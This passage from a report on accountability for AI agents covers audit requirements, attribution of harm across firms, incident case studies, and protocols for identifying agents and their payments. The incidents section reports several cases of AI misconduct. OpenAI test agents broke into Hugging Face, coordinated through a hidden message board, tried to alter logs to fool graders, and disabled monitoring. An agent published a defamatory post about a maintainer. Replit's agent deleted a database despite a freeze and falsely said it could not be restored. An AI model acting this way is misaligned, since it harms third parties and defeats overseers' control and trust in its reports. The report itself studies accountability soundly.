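Restoring a moment exactly is hard because a saved state can leave out something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment and continued from each with a fixed sequence of actions and no AI model. The simulated tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position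 in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

An investigator who only compared the copies with each other would have thought the replay was accurate. But the task ended with the same result in every run, so the experiment doesn't show that such errors would change a verdict. Exact replay may also be impossible when the model runs on another company's servers. The agency would then have to compare many runs, and it would need the original fare list, since the airline's prices will have changed.

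*CARE* (2026) describes a process of this kind for customer-service agents in commercial use. Where possible, the process reruns a failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If this doesn't isolate a cause, the case gets the label "multi-cause or unknown". That label is better than blaming whichever component changed most recently, though a company under pressure to close a complaint may not like it.

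### Can an agent's reasoning explain what it did?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can save this text. Birkholz and colleagues warned that it may not reflect what produced the action, but the agency can test it in the same way as the advertisement.

Suppose the agent wrote that business class was the best choice because the user might need to change the date. The agency restores the agent, tells it that the date is fixed, and checks whether it still buys business class. If it usually does, the stated reason did not decide the purchase. Without such a test, the stated reason is only a lead for the investigator.

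Reasoning with no sign of doubt is also poor evidence that the model checked its work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and four co-authors, who placed the same false claims either in a model's own reasoning or in a message from a user or tool. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a claim explicitly when it appeared to come from a user or tool. The claims concerned mathematics and logic, so the size of the effect may differ when an agent makes a purchase.

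Saved reasoning is more useful as evidence of what information the model had. If the agent wrote "the limit is €300" and then paid €1,180, the limit almost certainly reached the model, so the agency can't plausibly blame a lost message. A copy of the model's input is still better evidence, because saved reasoning can omit information the model received or include information it made up. Chen and colleagues similarly think the important gap in most logs is missing input rather than missing reasoning.

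### What an auditor needs

Nian and colleagues, whose definition of accountability came up earlier, break an audit into five requirements. They call these dimensions of auditability:

| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | For the wrong ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it | The fare, class and terms it ordered |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, refusals and approvals | Whether the airline rejected an earlier order |
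| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | The price limit in force at the time |
| Responsibility attribution | The whole chain of people and programs behind the action | The user, the assistant, the agency and the airline |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have altered the record | Hashes and signatures on each entry |

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however long the log is. If the agency doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent needed approval or got it. The auditor also needs context. In the paper's example, a safety check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell that the agent first tried to send a different version.

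Nian and colleagues divide the tools for meeting these requirements into three classes, according to when they work. "Detect" tools inspect an agent's code before anyone uses the agent. "Enforce" tools check each action as it happens, and can block and record it. "Recover" tools reconstruct events afterwards from the surviving evidence. They argue that a deployer needs all three, because inspecting code can't show what an agent will do, and investigators can't later recover data that nobody recorded.

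They give measurements for each class:

- For detection, a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. These are security flaws rather than missing records, so they are only indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to audit.
- For enforcement, a program called Aegis checked each tool call before it ran. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The typical delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to respond. Aegis recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.
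- For recovery, the researchers had each agent leave a hidden statistical pattern in its text. An investigator with the right key can use the patterns to work out who wrote which passage after someone has removed the names. In teams of four to six agents, this assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test with every identifier stripped out, the score for naming the agent was only 22% to 24%, though other methods reached 4% at most.

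The recovery result shows that some responsibility can still be traced after a log is lost, but only if the deployer planned for the loss. Each agent has to add its pattern while it writes, so the method would not help with an agent whose deployer never installed it. The method also identifies only who wrote a passage, and the writer may not have caused the harm. For example, if the airline's agent accurately repeats the agency's mistake, the pattern will point to the airline.

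The same researchers developed all three tools, and they acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Their results show that several parts of an audit are practical. No one has yet tested whether those parts together can produce a verdict that a company would accept when it has money to lose.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a different kind of record, a tamper-evident log of a model's history from training through deployment and later monitoring. As Nian and colleagues describe it, the log records approvals and who was responsible for each event, but doesn't cover an agent's tool calls or delegations. So it might show that a manager at the agency approved a new version of the model two days before the purchase, but not what the agent did with the user's request. An investigator could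 need both this log and a record of the agent's actions, since a fault that began with an update may not be visible in the log of one purchase.

### Many hands

Sometimes each agent's action is acceptable but the combination causes harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one seems responsible for it.

Suppose the user sets a limit of €300, and a ticket wholesaler stands between the agency and the airline. Each of the three firms lets its agent go 20% above the limit it receives, to avoid losing a good seat. The user's assistant passes on a limit of €360. The agency's agent adds 20% and passes on €432. The wholesaler's agent adds another 20% and buys a ticket for €518. Each agent has kept to its firm's rule, which seems reasonable on its own, but the user has paid 73% more than the limit.

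If one company ran all three agents, it could find the problem and change the rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that failures can arise between different organisations' agents, where no single organisation's controls reach. It distinguishes agents run by one organisation, agents run by several organisations that have agreed on shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. The three ticket firms could agree to stop adding margins if they all used the same marketplace, but on the open internet there may be nobody who can make them stop.

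It isn't known how often this happens between firms. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 logs from multi-agent systems, which found that poor coordination and faulty system design did as much damage as individual models' errors. This suggests the problem is common even when the agents don't belong to different firms.

Better provenance would help. If the original €300 limit were included in every message, the wholesaler's agent could see that €518 was far too much and refuse to buy. The harm might be prevented altogether if any one of the agents checked the original limit. After a purchase, the user could follow the limit from €300 to €360 to €432 and see how the price grew.

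But full provenance would not settle who caused the overcharge, because that also depends on the highest price the user would have accepted, and the firms' records would be the same whatever that price was. Suppose an investigator reruns the purchase without one firm's margin, and the price falls to €432. If the user would have accepted up to €450, removing any one of the three margins would have prevented the harm, so by this test all three firms caused it. If the user would have accepted only up to €400, removing one margin would not have prevented the harm, so by the same test none of the firms caused it.

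The experiments also suggest that knowing where information came from is not enough to show what caused a failure. In one failure that Guo and colleagues examined, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. A provenance record would link the wrong answer to a correct source without showing that the agent had misread it. Across four sets of logs, adding information about which step relied on which changed the score for finding the faulty step by −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points. Judging whether each agent had used its sources properly added another 2.4 to 3.4 points. Those agents all worked within one system on one task, whereas three firms with different interests would also argue about what proper use means.

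Who should answer for a failure depends on what each party was supposed to do. Researchers assign blame by different rules in their own tests. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive mistake, while Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to. If one agent makes up a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, the first agent is to blame under Zhang's rule and the second under Chen's. The log is the same in both cases, but each rule rests on a decision about who had which duty, which is not a finding from the log.

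Firms can make that decision before anything goes wrong. Their contract could require the agency to compare the final price with the user's original limit before it pays. The agency would then be responsible for the €518 ticket, even though it added only one of the three margins. The user could show this with only the limit, the price and proof of purchase.

Without such a contract, the firms can at least agree on which events are in dispute. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) recommends that shared records keep basic references separate from disputed conclusions about cause and responsibility. The three firms' common record would identify the purchase, the original limit and each message, and each firm could attach its own explanation under its own name. If the record instead listed the overcharge as "agency error", the agency would have to accept the blame in order to use the record.

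## Did records lead to someone answering in real incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had a detailed log of what the agents did but didn't know who was running them, and OpenAI didn't know about the break-in. The two companies connected their records a week after the intrusion ended, and both have published accounts of it.

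### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that moved through several internal systems over a weekend and reached some private datasets and credentials. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events. It used AI to reconstruct the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers.

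The company worked out that autonomous agents were responsible and that their software resembled a tool for security research, but it didn't know which model they used. It considered a commercial model tricked into breaking its rules or an open model with no restrictions, but neither was right. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model running with some safeguards switched off for a test. The log was good enough to reconstruct the whole intrusion, but it did not identify OpenAI as the company behind it.

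### The records that made the link

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI writes in its technical report that nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face. The agents had triggered the alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, separately from the breach.

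OpenAI's investigators traced other files from the tests to an account on an outside storage service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted the company again. Three things matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in.
- The same storage account had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The network name of an OpenAI server had turned up there too.

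OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that the incidents were probably connected, and went public on 21 July.

These records were ordinary traces of a break-in, not agent identifiers or delegation chains. They were convincing because each company had collected its share independently. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the server name. Hugging Face might have traced the break-in to OpenAI from that name alone, but it would have been weak evidence without the credentials, because intruders often route their traffic through other people's servers.

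The quick attribution also involved some luck. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, OpenAI would have had less reason to search its files. A less willing company could have found the credentials and kept quiet. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose would probably not have helped, because the agents used real Hugging Face users' credentials and had no reason to present their own.

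### Warnings that OpenAI already had

OpenAI had recorded signs of trouble for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared server as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the server in the same way, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders took the server offline after finding that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

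According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though that estimate benefits from hindsight. People had looked at the actual alerts that came earlier, but OpenAI had no rule requiring someone to stop the test.

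OpenAI's internal records were most useful for explaining why the agents targeted Hugging Face, something Hugging Face could not have learned from its own log. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that the agents were searching for answers to tasks they couldn't otherwise complete.

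The agents were also a threat to the records. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to fool the software that graded them. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. But *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI later discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company therefore has to protect its logs from its agents, as well as convince outsiders that it hasn't edited the logs itself.

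### What OpenAI has had to answer for

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and had METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, review the models' behaviour. OpenAI's first explanations gave little detail. On 27 July the victim, Hugging Face, published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Two days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared OpenAI's release unfavourably with that timeline.

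*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 August that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all records of the breach, including notes its agent had left itself about escaping its controls. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, said they also wanted OpenAI to halt such tests until it could show they were under control. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. Members of a US Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive with questions about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

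California sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking restitution for people and organisations that lost money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI has publicly accepted that the agents were its own, so the argument is now largely about its conduct and records. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and cooperated with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

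Tracing the agents made this lawsuit possible, since California could not have sued an unknown operator. OpenAI has had to explain itself to the public and several governments. It has not yet had to pay anything in the California case, and its technical report mentions no compensation for Hugging Face.

### An agent whose owner nobody could name

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the chart-drawing software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post that used personal information from the internet and some invented details to accuse him of prejudice and insecurity.

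Willison (2026) noted at the time that the agent had an identifier, a GitHub account called @crabby-rathbun. But the account name did not show who had deployed the agent. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers without registering. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh concluded that whoever deployed the agent was responsible in theory but impossible to find in practice.

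As at Hugging Face, the records were better at showing what happened than who was responsible. Shambaugh used a reader's method to collect the account's public activity on GitHub and found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break, publishing the attack eight hours in. This suggests that no person was doing the work by hand, but someone could still have ordered the attack. Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove that they controlled the agent by posting an agreed key from one of its accounts.

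The operator came forward six days after the attack, still anonymous, and described the agent as a "social experiment". According to Shambaugh's post about the statement, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and said they usually sent the agent replies of five to ten words. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

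Shambaugh had no activity logs from outside GitHub to check this against. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent.

Even if the agent acted alone, the operator's share of the blame depends on who wrote the line "Don't stand down" in the text file that set the agent's personality. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line had appeared. The attack looks like a predictable result of careless instructions if the operator wrote it, but if the agent added it, the operator's main failing was not keeping watch. A dated history of the file could have settled this, and Shambaugh had asked for one. Instead the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated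 Harassment?* (2026).

Shambaugh got the agent shut down and received what he called a half-hearted apology. The operator faced no other known consequence, partly because Shambaugh did not pursue one. He found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. His word "impossible" may be too strong, because GitHub may have had an email address or network records that a court could have ordered it to disclose, though there is no sign that anyone tried to obtain them.

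The news site Ars Technica covered the same affair in an article containing quotations that AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Ars retracted the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to blame without seeing a log from the AI tool, because a named reporter had published the quotations on a known site.

### A deleted database

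The responsible company was equally obvious when an agent from Replit, a company that provides tools for building software, deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. The customer, a software investor named Jason Lemkin, was trying out the agent and had told it to make no changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

Lemkin posted extracts from the conversation to X. They showed that the instruction came before the deletion, which made it hard to blame the customer for an unclear request. They also recorded the agent's false claim that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

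The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". Like the explanations models give for their purchases, this was written after the event and is not evidence of a cause. Engineers would have learned more from the permissions in force at the time, which allowed the agent to delete live data during a freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised within days and called the deletion unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and said Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The log helped establish what had gone wrong, but the data was recovered from the backup. Replit also had a reason to respond quickly, since a customer was describing the failure in public and others could leave.

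### Account records at a model provider

A company that supplies a model can sometimes see misuse that the victims can't. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company noticed suspicious use of its model Claude in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out which accounts were involved. The users had directed agents against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

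Each target could see at most the activity on its own network, while Anthropic had the requests behind the whole campaign. Hugging Face had no such records when it published its disclosure, because it did not know which company to ask. Account records are also less useful when an operator spreads the work across providers, as MJ Rathbun's did.

The requests and replies also needed checking. Anthropic found that Claude had often exaggerated its results to the attackers, for example by reporting stolen credentials that did not work. An investigator who relied on Claude's reports would have overestimated the damage.

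Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but named no individuals and published little technical evidence that outsiders could check. There is no public record of anyone facing charges. Anthropic's records let it stop further misuse of those accounts, which is valuable even when nobody answers for the harm already done.

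### Logs that cost extra

An older case that involved no AI agents had already shown that it matters who can read a log. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China entered the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board examined the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

The US State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June, before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a rule to search a log of mailbox access for unusual entries, and the rule produced an alert. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. The department had the log only because it paid for a premium licence, so customers on cheaper licences could not have run the same check.

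The hackers had used a stolen signing key to create login tokens that Microsoft's systems accepted. The customer's log had revealed the intrusion, but nobody had a record that explained the theft of the key, and Microsoft could not establish how the hackers got it. Microsoft published a probable explanation in September 2023, then corrected it in March 2024 because it had found no evidence for an important step.

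In July 2023 Microsoft announced that it would give more customers access to detailed logs at no extra cost, and would keep standard audit logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It could make recommendations but not impose a penalty. Microsoft later tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before Congress. The hackers appear to have faced no public charges over the intrusion.

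### Which records mattered

| Incident | Useful records | Who held them | Time to attribution | Who was responsible | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Matching credentials, storage account and server name | Hugging Face and OpenAI | A week after the intrusion ended | OpenAI | Public reports, investigations and a lawsuit still in progress |
| matplotlib | Activity on GitHub | Public | Six days, when the operator came forward | An anonymous operator | The agent shut down |
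| Replit | Conversation and backup | Replit and its customer | Immediate | Replit | Apology, promised refund and product changes |
| Misuse of Claude | Account activity | Anthropic | About ten days of investigation | A state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Account bans |
| Microsoft email | Mailbox access log | Microsoft and customers with premium licences | About eight weeks after the intrusion began | A hacking group linked to China, with security failures by Microsoft | Wider access to logs and changes at Microsoft |

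In the Hugging Face and Microsoft cases, the crucial step was a comparison or warning from an organisation outside the company whose systems had failed. Hugging Face could confirm which credentials the intruder had taken, and the State Department could tell Microsoft about access that Microsoft had missed. More logging inside OpenAI might have helped its staff stop the agents sooner, but staff had already responded to several alerts without permanently stopping the tests.

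No purpose-built agent identifier, delegation record or tamper-evident log played a known part in any of these incidents, so the incidents are weak evidence about how well such systems would work. In the matplotlib case, a verified link to an owner would have supplied what was missing if GitHub had required one and the operator had registered honestly.

Finding the responsible party also led to different results from case to case. Replit answered within days because its identity was obvious and it had customers to keep. OpenAI has faced investigations and a lawsuit since the two companies matched their records, but no court has yet decided whether it must pay. The groups behind the two espionage campaigns have faced no known punishment, even though Anthropic and Microsoft publicly attributed the attacks to them.

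A handful of publicised cases can't show how often records lead to someone answering for the harm. Harm that nobody notices or traces is less likely to become a well-documented case, and companies choose much of what they publish about their own failures. Calculating a rate would require counting all harmful incidents involving agents, including those where the victim never found anyone to complain to.

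## Do websites and payment networks admit agents because they can identify them?

A website has to decide whether to admit an agent when the first request arrives, before there is any harm to trace. If traceability enables wide deployment, sites that used to turn agents away should start admitting them once the agents can prove who they are.

Sites have several reasons to want that proof, and not all of them are good for the agent. Flanagan mentions settling who is liable for a bad purchase, keeping attackers out, and giving agents a more efficient service than a page designed for people. Flanagan adds that shops that earn money from advertisements and upgrades have a commercial reason, because an agent that compares prices and buys exactly what its user needs won't see either.

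### Names, addresses and signatures

The simplest way to recognise an agent is by its user-agent string, a short text that browsers and crawlers normally send with each request. The OpenAI agent that fetches live pages for ChatGPT, for example, uses the name "ChatGPT-User". But any other program can send the same text, and an agent can just as easily send the text of an ordinary Chrome browser. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that even honest agents may have reason to send a browser's text, because many of them work inside a real browser and need pages to display properly.

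Network addresses are harder to fake. An agent's operator can publish the addresses its requests come from, and a site can check each request against the list. But many agents run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses belong to the cloud company, so a listed address is weak evidence of which firm runs the agent. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may carry a bad reputation from an earlier owner. The method also fails for an agent that runs in a browser on the user's computer, because its requests come from the user's home connection.

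In a third method, Web Bot Auth, the agent signs its requests with a private key. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the current draft for an Internet Engineering Task Force working group.

### One signed request

Suppose the assistant from the wrong-ticket example asks the booking agency's website for fares, and that the assistant's maker owns the web address assistant.example. The request could look like this, with the long values shortened:

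```
GET /fares HTTP/1.1
Host: booking-agency.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                      "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1778752860;expires=1778752920;
                 keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k2qG...:
```

The last three headers are new. The first gives the web address where the maker publishes its public keys. The second lists what the signature covers, when it starts and expires (here one minute apart), and which key to use. The third is the signature itself. The process works as follows:

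1. Beforehand, the maker generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard location on assistant.example.
2. The assistant signs the listed parts of its request with the private key.
3. The agency's server reads the address in the first header. If it doesn't already hold that maker's keys, it fetches the directory over a secure connection.
4. It picks the key that matches the "keyid", which is a hash of the public key.
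5. It checks the signature against the request it actually received, and checks that the minute isn't over.
6. If everything matches, it records the address of the directory as the agent's identifier. It can then allow, slow down or block that agent under its own rules.

The agency's server has to record which address each key came from. If it looked up the key alone, an attacker could publish a key on their own site, let the server store it, and then send a request that names assistant.example but is signed with the attacker's key. The server would accept the signature and attribute the request to the wrong company.

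A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at assistant.example signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave users' identities and delegation out of the protocol and warn that a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track. The identifier therefore usually identifies a product or its supplier. To learn which user or running copy is behind a request, the agency still needs a login or a token like those described earlier.

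The draft also lets the signature cover only the site's name and the agent's own address, and recommends that it expire within 24 hours. Anyone who obtained such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. None of the standard parts covers the body of a request, where an order's contents would normally be, so the signature is poor evidence of what the agent ordered unless the agent adds and signs a hash of the body.

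### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth was in use before it was a standard. Cloudflare, which relays traffic between many websites and their visitors, added it to its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025, more than a year before the IETF working group adopted its first draft in September 2026. Crawlbase (2026), a vendor's blog, notes that Cloudflare also began blocking AI crawlers by default on 1 July 2025 and opened a trial in which crawlers pay for access. Crawlbase argues that the timing was deliberate, because a site has to identify a crawler to charge it.

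According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its agents' requests, and Amazon's cloud service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, signs requests by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures, but Lumar describes the method as "still niche on the open web".

That is a software company's summary of other companies' announcements. There seems to be no independent count of how many agent requests carry a signature, how many sites treat signed requests differently, or how often one agent impersonates another. Unsigned requests don't help in counting impersonations. Meunier and Major point out that most web requests are unsigned, so a missing signature isn't evidence that the sender is a machine or has anything to hide.

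### Paying through an agent

For a purchase, a bank also needs reason to believe the customer agreed to pay. The three best-known schemes handle this in different places.

Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It uses signed web requests of the same kind, with a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can add two signed objects, one that helps the merchant recognise the customer and one that carries payment details. A shared random number ties both to the request. The merchant checks the signature with a key from Visa, so Visa vouches for the agent.

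Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, relies more on the card number. Mastercard registers an agent and issues it an "agentic token", a substitute card number tied to that agent and to the customer's consent. The bank can recognise an agent's purchase from the number.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from September 2025, is the most explicit about what the user authorised. It uses signed documents called mandates. If the user of the travel assistant wants it to buy while they are at work, the design works roughly like this:

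1. The assistant writes down its understanding of the request, and the user signs it on their phone. This is the intent mandate.
2. The assistant sends the mandate to the booking agency, which puts together an offer and signs it. The agency has now committed itself to that ticket at that price.
3. If the user is available, they see the offer and sign it too, which makes it a cart mandate. If not, the intent mandate is the evidence of what they wanted.
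4. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

The intent mandate for the ticket might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | One economy ticket from Paris to Lisbon, at most €300 |
| Merchants | Any |
| Refundable | Yes |
| Expires | 14 May 2026, 18:00 |
| Signature | Made with a key on the user's phone |

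Suppose the agency sells the business-class ticket for €1,180 and the user disputes the charge. If the user signed a cart mandate for that ticket, they approved it, so it will be hard to blame the agent. If they signed only the intent mandate, the bank can compare it with the agency's signed offer and see that the price, class and refund terms don't match. Unlike the six linked records in the earlier example, these two documents are enough to show that the purchase broke the user's terms without anyone reconstructing what the agents told each other.

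They are less useful if the description reads "a cheap flight to Lisbon". AP2's first version had separate fields for merchants, products, refunds and expiry, but a price limit belonged in the plain-language description. A computer can check "refundable: yes" automatically, but another model or a person has to decide whether €340 is cheap.

### Who loses the money?

AP2's mandates are evidence in a dispute, which is still decided under the card networks' existing procedures. Those procedures developed to handle stolen cards and goods that never arrived, and an agent's mistake is neither. In the United States, for example, federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who appointed the assistant and gave it a card has given it some authority,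 so the bank could reasonably treat the wrong ticket as a dispute with the merchant instead of as fraud.

That leaves the user, the agency and the assistant's maker. A signed limit helps the user in a dispute with the agency, because the agency received the limit and sold the ticket anyway. The agency may reply that it filled the order the assistant placed. A card dispute normally moves money between the customer's bank and the merchant. Even if the assistant caused the error, the agency would have to recover its loss from the maker separately, under a contract if they have one.

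How well any of this works is hard to judge because little has been published about its use. Visa said in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, which is the scale of a trial. The number of disputed purchases, and who paid for them, would be much more informative.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-documented dispute over an unidentified agent is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step. Comet did not send Amazon a user-agent string indicating that an AI agent was active.

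In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon says it blocked the Comet assistant in August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that got round the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered Comet's identifying string to get round the block. Kaba demanded that Perplexity identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them, so an agent that met both demands could still be shut out of the store.

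Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It cited risks to customers' data and a worse shopping experience. RetailWire reports that Amazon also had a commercial complaint, because when an agent loads a page with advertisements, Amazon has to detect the visit and exclude it from the advertisers' bills. Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts Perplexity's argument that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's income from advertising and upselling.

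A district judge sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and barred Perplexity's assistant, Comet, from the store while the case continued. The appeals court put that order on hold and then, on 4 August, cancelled it. The question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Amazon said Perplexity does, because Perplexity's servers direct the assistant. Perplexity compared Comet to a browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout, and said its servers never contact Amazon's.

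Writing for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) agreed with Perplexity, reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" and that the user enters Amazon's system with the assistant's help. Smith added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity, which Congress is unlikely to have intended. Amazon also offered little evidence of harm. It said in its declarations that the assistant "may not select the best price", and its expert's only security example involving a shopping site was not about Amazon.

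The ruling is narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law, and whether it would count as entering Amazon's servers if it had more control over the assistant. Smith also noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Because the August ruling depends on the facts before the court, that accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it.

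Comet worked through the customer's own account, so Amazon could trace an order to someone who had agreed to its terms and hold that person accountable. It presumably had a name, a delivery address and a card for every purchase. But it couldn't easily tell whether a person or a program was clicking, and it wanted to know so that it could set conditions for agents or refuse them.

### Agents that give their names

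Amazon has also turned away agents that do identify themselves. In November 2025 it added two of OpenAI's agents, "ChatGPT-User" and "OAI-SearchBot", to its robots.txt file, where a website lists the crawlers it doesn't want. According to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), OpenAI's economists credit these agents with helping to answer about 50 million shopping questions a day. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and that a bot can ignore it. So the ban works only on agents that give their real names and follow the rules, and an agent that calls itself Chrome can still use the site.

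In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Constantin adds that Amazon told reporters Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

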